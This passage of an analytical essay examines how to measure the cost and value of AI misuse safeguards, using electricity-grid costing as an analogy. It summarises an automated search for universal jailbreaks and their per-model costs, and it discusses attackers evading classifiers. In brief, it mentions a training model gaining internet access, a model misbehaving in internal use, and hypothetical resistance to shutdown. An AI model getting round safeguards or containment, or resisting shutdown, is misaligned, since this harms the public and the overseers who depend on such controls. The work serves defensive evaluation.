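| Units of output differ in value | A MWh at 3 a.m. sells for less than one on a hot evening | Blocking a prank counts as much as blocking a weapons request |
| Marginal value falls | Later solar plants earn lower prices than the first | A second classifier has fewer attempts left to stop |
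| Outputs are correlated | Solar plants all stop at sunset | Similar classifiers miss the same attempts |
| Some items are complements | Batteries store surplus solar power | Human reviewers act on a monitor's alarms |
| Costs fall on others | Other plants stand idle more often | Reviewers get more cases and users get more refusals |

Stopped attempts could differ in value even more than units of electricity do. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 attempts would each do a thousand times as much harm as any of the others. One safeguard stops all 990 ordinary attempts and none of the serious ones, and another stops only five serious attempts. If each safeguard costs 1, the first costs 0.10 per 100 attempts stopped and the second costs 20, but the second prevents about five times as much harm. Levelized cost undervalues gas turbines built for peak hours in the same way.

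Some safeguards might be worth having even if they currently stop nothing. Dung and Mai suggest keeping alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, for example if AI systems began to resist being shut down. Such a method would resemble a power plant that a grid operator keeps for rare emergencies. In an ordinary year the method would prevent no harm, so its cost per harm prevented would be infinite and it would come last in a standalone ranking.

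An average over a class of safeguards hides falling marginal value, just as an average over solar plants does. If a developer grouped A and B as "classifiers", it would credit each with 460 attempts, half their joint total. Someone deciding whether to buy B would then expect it to add 23 times as much as it does. Cantor and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, average capacity credits can leave a grid with too little firm capacity.

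Correlation wastes output from both safeguards and power plants. Both classifiers would stop the same 880 attempts, so most of B's work duplicates A's, much as new wind farms may produce power when the grid already has a surplus. Grid operators know that solar plants will stop at sunset and can plan for it, but a developer usually learns what two classifiers both miss only after testing them together or after an attack.

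When safeguards are complements, standalone figures can be meaningless. Suppose the 1,000 harmful attempts are hidden among a million requests, and a reviewer can read 1,000 requests. Reading at random, the reviewer will find about one harmful attempt, and a monitor that only raises alarms will stop none. If the monitor flags 1,000 requests, of which 600 are harmful, the reviewer can stop all 600. The monitor's cost per attempt stopped would be infinite if it were used alone, and the reviewer's would be 600 times what it is when the two work together. Removing the monitor would let through 599 of the attempts they stop together, and removing the reviewer would let through all 600. These losses add up to nearly twice the total stopped, whereas in the earlier example they added up to far less than the total. Dividing the credit between the monitor and the reviewer would be as arbitrary as dividing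 it between solar plants and batteries, which Utility Dive calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

A safeguard's standalone figure can also improve because part of its cost moves to someone else. Suppose the developer replaces A with a cruder version that stops the same attempts but costs 0.6 instead of 1. The new version also flags many harmless accounts, and clearing them adds 0.7 to the review team's staff costs. A's standalone figure falls from 0.11 to 0.07 per 100, but A and C together now cost 3.3 instead of 3. The developer pays for both, so it could notice the increase. If the cruder classifier instead refused harmless requests, the cost would fall on users, such as the security teams that Talos describes, and would not appear in the developer's financial records.

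### Where safeguards differ from power plants

Unlike the weather, attackers look for gaps. Suppose the people behind a quarter of the 1,000 attempts learn to word requests so that they get past both A and B. The two classifiers would then let 310 attempts through instead of 80. C would stop 217 of those, up from 56, while B would stop only 15 that A misses, down from 20. C's advantage over B therefore grows as attackers adapt, and a test on old attacks understates it. But attackers could also learn what the reviewers miss, and then C would no longer fail independently.

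FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran a search of this kind. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, and their software recombined the parts into new attacks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They were looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. Such a jailbreak gets past all of a model's safeguards on most requests, however well each safeguard performs in its own test. FAR.AI found hundreds of them on the two weakest models. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many.

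Weather changes too, and Cantor and colleagues criticise grid operators for assuming that future weather will resemble the past. But the climate does not change in response to where an operator builds its wind farms. A planner can use decades of records to estimate how often calm evenings coincide with high demand, but a developer's estimate of how often A and B fail together may be wrong within weeks, because publishing or deploying the pair gives attackers a reason to look for attacks that defeat both.

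The lack of prices and meters is probably a bigger obstacle, since the repairs to levelized cost all depend on such data. The most serious attempts may also be too rare for a developer to learn from its own record. Suppose there are five a year, and that A and B would let through an average of 0.4 of them, while A and C would let through 0.15. In about two years out of three, A and B would let none through, and the developer would see no sign that it had chosen the worse pair. Even over ten years, it could expect only about four failures with A and B, against one or two with A and C. Some failures might also go unnoticed, since harm can occur elsewhere and long after the conversation.

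Developers therefore have to rely on simulated attacks. An electricity planner who disputes a levelized cost can later compare it with what the plant produced, but a developer who disputes the figure for C has no such record. As a result, errors in standalone figures could persist longer than they did in electricity.

A safeguard also protects people less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. FAR.AI calculated what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each model. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field FAR.AI tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal jailbreak cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. It expects attackers to try several other models if one refuses to help.

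Suppose 60% of the attackers that A and C stop get equivalent help from another model. The two safeguards then prevent harm from 388 attempts instead of 970, and the cost per 100 rises from 0.31 to 0.77. If the 60% applies equally to everything that A, B and C stop, their ranking does not change. It could change if the 70 additional attempts that C stops were all requests that only this developer's model can answer. Stopping them would then prevent harm in all 70 cases, compared with only 8 of B's 20.

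This makes the safeguards of rival developers complements. If two models are equally useful to attackers, guarding only one may prevent very little misuse, while guarding both may prevent a lot. Each developer, considering only its own decision, could therefore conclude that a safeguard isn't worth its cost. The nearest equivalent in electricity is a country that closes its coal plants and imports coal power from its neighbours. A safeguard on the most capable model can still be valuable while less capable models remain poorly guarded, because those models may not be capable enough to help an attacker, and an attacker who has to try several models may give up or attract attention. FAR.AI's conclusion that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model therefore goes a little too far.

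### When a standalone figure is enough

A developer who will use only one of A and B can still rely on standalone figures to choose between them. The two classifiers stop the same number of attempts, and mostly the same ones, so A is the better choice at two thirds of the price. The choice is like one between two solar designs for the same site.

The figures are also useful for judging changes that make an existing safeguard cheaper. If engineers can make A for 0.2 instead of 1 without changing which attempts it stops or whom it refuses, every set that includes A becomes 0.8 cheaper, so the change is worthwhile regardless of B and C. Anthropic made roughly this kind of improvement when it replaced a small screening classifier with a probe, although the probe did not catch exactly the same requests. Tracking the cost of one type of safeguard over several years would be useful in the same way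 as tracking the levelized cost of solar.

Publishing cost figures can also help outsiders hold developers to account. A company that calls a safeguard unaffordable has more to explain if a rival has reported that a similar one uses 1% of its computing. FAR.AI complains that developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each model with its predecessor, which can show improvement without showing whether the model is secure. Its leaderboard tests every model with the same attacks. This supports a common measure, but not necessarily a separate price for each safeguard, because FAR.AI prices a model's whole set of safeguards. Its price is also what an attacker would pay to find a way through those safeguards, while a cost per safeguard is based on what the developer pays to stop attackers. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are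 not market prices.

A whole-set price has the opposite weakness. A developer that learns its model can be broken for $58 cannot tell from that price alone which safeguard to improve, or what the improvement would cost. Measuring every combination of safeguards would help, and exact Shapley values require it, but the number of combinations rises from seven for three safeguards to 1,023 for ten. Standalone figures for ten safeguards need only ten tests, and a journalist or official can check them without understanding how the safeguards interact.

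Standalone figures are most accurate for a developer with no safeguards, because the first safeguard adds exactly what it does alone. In the example, such a developer should choose A, as the ranking suggests. The ranking should also be a fair guide for a model whose few safeguards leave most attacks unblocked. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Cost per attempt stopped may therefore be a reasonable way for the makers of the least protected models to choose where to start. Developers with several safeguards have more reason to distrust it, just as levelized cost was a worse guide on grids with more wind or solar power.

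## How could the cost of safeguards be reported better?

The simplest alternative to reporting a separate cost for each safeguard is to report one cost for all of them, along with the risk that remains. This is like reporting the cost of a whole electricity grid at a stated reliability. The developer adds up its spending on computing and staff, and lists delays and wrongful refusals alongside the total. It doesn't have to divide shared expenses between safeguards.

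Measuring the remaining risk is the hard part. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could do it. The developer sets a threshold for the most harm it will allow its AI assistant to add in an average year. It worries about novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A paid "red team" attacks the system and records how long it takes to get harmful requests answered. The developer combines those times with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist.

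Suppose an attempt takes a novice ten weeks without AI and four weeks with an unguarded assistant. If getting around the safeguards adds five weeks, the attempt takes nine weeks, and a novice who would give up after eight weeks never finishes. The developer might repeat this for novices with more or less patience and estimate 10 units of harm a year without the assistant, 50 with an unguarded one and 13 with a guarded one. The guarded assistant adds 3 units, which is within a target of 5.

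A figure for the whole set of safeguards can establish whether a model is safe enough to release and what that safety costs. It also allows a fair comparison between two developers whose equally capable models meet the same target. But if the set is too expensive, the total doesn't show which safeguards to cut. The risk estimate is also shaky because it depends on guesses about how long novices will keep trying. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

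### Removal tests

To find out what one safeguard contributes, a developer can switch it off and leave the rest on. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. It gives two differences:

Cost of the safeguard = cost of the full set − cost of the set without it

Harm it prevents = harm without it − harm with the full set

The first difference may not equal the safeguard's own running cost. If a monitor costs 2 to run and its false alarms add 1 in review costs, removing it saves 3. Removing a cheap screen that runs before an expensive classifier can even raise the total cost, because the classifier then has to process more inputs.

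Anthropic's 2025 test of its classifiers was a removal test of this kind, but the researchers treated the input and output classifiers as one safeguard, so the result doesn't show whether both were necessary. Yang's study did more to separate safeguards by measuring what a list of rules caught that three AI judges had missed.

Clymer and colleagues propose something close to a removal test for account bans. To avoid interrupting the red team's search for weaknesses, the developer tells its members when it would have banned them, instead of banning them, and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If someone needs 40 hours to get past the other safeguards and would have lost six accounts doing so, and each new account takes 10 hours to get, the bans add 60 hours. A more sensitive classifier would trigger more bans, so even this figure applies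 only to a particular set of safeguards.

Some safeguards cannot simply be switched off. To compare a model with and without refusal training, a developer needs a second version trained to answer every request, and the two versions may differ in other ways. Developers also tend to change several things at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, after a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, the company improved its alignment training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring access. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after these changes would measure only their combined effect.

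A removal test is good for deciding whether to drop one safeguard, but it is unsafe for deciding whether to drop two that overlap, as with the two teams that each shut down a classifier. Testing the removal of pairs solves that problem but requires more tests.

### Pairing cost with contribution

A developer could also make it a rule to publish a safeguard's cost only with its marginal contribution. EIA similarly reports a power plant's value beside its levelized cost. In the earlier example of classifiers A and B and a review team C, the developer would report that C costs 2 and stops 70 more attempts in every 1,000 when added to A, or 56 when added to A and B.

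EIA plots cost against value for each region instead of relying on a single national pair of figures. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal, and EIA repeats the exercise under different assumptions about fuel supply and regulation. A table of safeguards could likewise give each one's contribution to several common sets. It would have no break-even line, though, unless the developer said what preventing harm was worth. If stopping 100 attempts is worth 5 units of cost, adding C to A brings 3.5 units of benefit for a cost of 2, while adding B brings 1 unit for a cost of 1.5.

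This kind of report helps readers decide which safeguard to add next. It fails when a reader's existing safeguards resemble none of the sets in the table, or when someone quotes a safeguard's cost without its contribution.

### The cheapest set at each level of protection

Choosing among whole sets requires a frontier, which lists the cheapest set that achieves each level of protection. The same three safeguards give this one:

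| Cheapest set | Cost | Attempts let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| A | 1 | 100 |
| A and B | 2.5 | 80 |
| A and C | 3 | 30 |
| All three | 4.5 | 24 |

The other sets are not on the frontier because, for each one, another set costs less and protects at least as well. A developer that may let through no more than 50 attempts should choose A and C. A regulator can also use the frontier to see what a stricter target would cost. Reducing the attempts let through from 80 to 30 adds 0.5 to the cost, but reducing them from 30 to 24 adds another 1.5.

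The cheap step requires the developer to replace B with C. If the developer has already paid to develop B, dropping it saves only its running cost, so the step costs more than 0.5. A frontier for a developer with no safeguards can therefore mislead one that already has some.

Costs in different units complicate the frontier but don't rule it out. A set of safeguards belongs on the frontier if no other set is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Of the four classifier systems in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, only the last two qualify. The third beats the first two on every measure, while the fourth uses less computing than the third but refuses more requests. The developer still has to choose between them. Small differences in test results can also change which systems qualify. The second system had less than 1% more vulnerabilities per attack than the third,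 so a slightly luckier test would have put it on the frontier.

### How many attacks a test needs

Five safeguards that are each on or off have 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Good combinations rarely fail, so each needs many test attacks. Suppose one combination lets through 1% of attacks and another 2%. A standard formula gives the number of attacks, n, that a tester should try on each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

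Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, n is 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 attacks on each combination. The tester would expect about 23 attacks to succeed against one combination and 46 against the other. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, n rises to about 23,500.

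| What the developer tests, with five safeguards | Combinations | Attacks, at 2,300 each |
|---|---|---|
| The full set | 1 | 2,300 |
| The full set, and each safeguard removed | 6 | 13,800 |
| The same, and each pair removed | 16 | 36,800 |
| Every combination | 32 | 73,600 |

Software can send this many prompts, but the formula holds only if the attacks are independent, and automated attacks are often variations on one idea. If the attacks come in groups of 20, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as many attacks, or about 11,000 per combination. Human attackers try more varied attacks but are slow. At half an hour per attack, comparing two combinations would take 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

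Testing combinations on the same attacks saves a lot of this effort. Suppose the better combination is the worse one plus a classifier that can only block requests. Any attack that gets past the better combination then also gets past the worse one, and about 800 attacks tried on both are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. If all five safeguards only allow or block requests, the developer can record each safeguard's verdict on every attack and use those records to work out the results for all 32 combinations. This method doesn't work when a safeguard rewrites the request before passing it on, or when attackers adapt to the safeguards they face. Real attackers do adapt, so a test with fixed prompts probably makes the safeguards look better than they are.

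Another way to save effort is to weaken the safeguards on purpose during tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests loosening their thresholds to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. This also makes failures more common. If the two combinations fail 10% and 20% of the time when loosened, about 200 attacks on each would be enough to tell them apart. The developer then has to assume that the combination that does better at the loose setting also does better at the real one.

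### What official guidance and safety cases include

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It says developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is sufficient. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole set of safeguards or on single components. None of the steps covers what the safeguards cost.

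The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing everything at once is often impractical, and recommends Clymer and colleagues' approach of testing components separately and combining the results. That approach deserves some caution, since Alotaibi and Ahmed found that seven safeguards together refused far more harmless prompts than separate tests had predicted. Clymer and colleagues measure "cost" as the attacker's time, and their example puts no price on the developer's own work.

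Their estimate forms part of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but doubts that it can soon be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

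OpenAI's proposal covers several safeguards together. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists its three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring, and notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Neither account mentions a requirement to state costs.

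By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company judges at each stage whether its combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access, and admits that the requirements slow its releases. OpenAI has published some costs, but only piecemeal. In August it published its 20% estimate for monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the overhead. The August statement doesn't estimate how much risk the monitoring removes. In September, after a model in training gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

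A safety case would be a sensible place to collect such figures, because it already describes the whole set of safeguards and the risk they have to control. There is a precedent in British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. This means weighing the cost of a further precaution against the risk it would remove. The AI Security Institute could also add costs to its guidance. In October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need, along with plans to develop them with industry.

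Putting the cost and the safety argument in one document carries a risk. Dung and Mai point out that the more a safety measure costs, the stronger the incentive to proceed without it. A manager who sees the cost first may find the remaining risk easier to accept. Reviewers could avoid this by deciding whether each set of safeguards meets the target before comparing the costs of the sets that do.

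### Stale figures, attackers and flattering baselines

Any of these reports can go out of date quickly. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer retrains its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks, so by the time a week-long removal test ends, the set of safeguards it measured has changed. A report is still worth publishing, but it should date each figure and name the other safeguards and the attacks used. Clymer and colleagues' risk estimate looks only one month ahead, and the developer has to keep testing while the model is in use. A cost report could follow the same schedule, with the full range of removal tests reserved for major changes.

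The objection that publication may help attackers is stronger, at least for removal tests. An attacker who reads that one classifier stops most attempts to get help with chemical weapons knows where to concentrate. The cost and overall performance of the whole set of safeguards reveal much less. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant third parties and publishing a version that may be redacted. techUK (2024), a trade association, reported that the institute would keep the details of its own testing confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results. Developers could similarly publish the cost of the whole set and give the removal tests to auditors in confidence. But journalists and rival researchers could then no longer check the most informative figures.

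Developers can also choose a baseline that makes a safeguard look better. Suppose monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers, and it covers 30% of everything the company runs. The company could truthfully report an overhead of 20% of the monitored computing, 17% of that computing plus its monitoring, or 6% of all its computing before monitoring. It can choose the baseline for protection just as freely, and almost any classifier looks impressive on a model without refusal training. Fixed definitions would help, but only if someone can check that developers follow them. For example, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the values of OpenAI's proposed measure of model capability are hard to compare between laboratories and come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

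*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. An auditor who receives only the developer's spreadsheet has much the same problem. To check a removal test, the auditor has to repeat it, which requires access to a dangerous model with some of its safeguards switched off. The developer would have to provide that access under strict security, and should include the cost of doing so in the whole-set figure.
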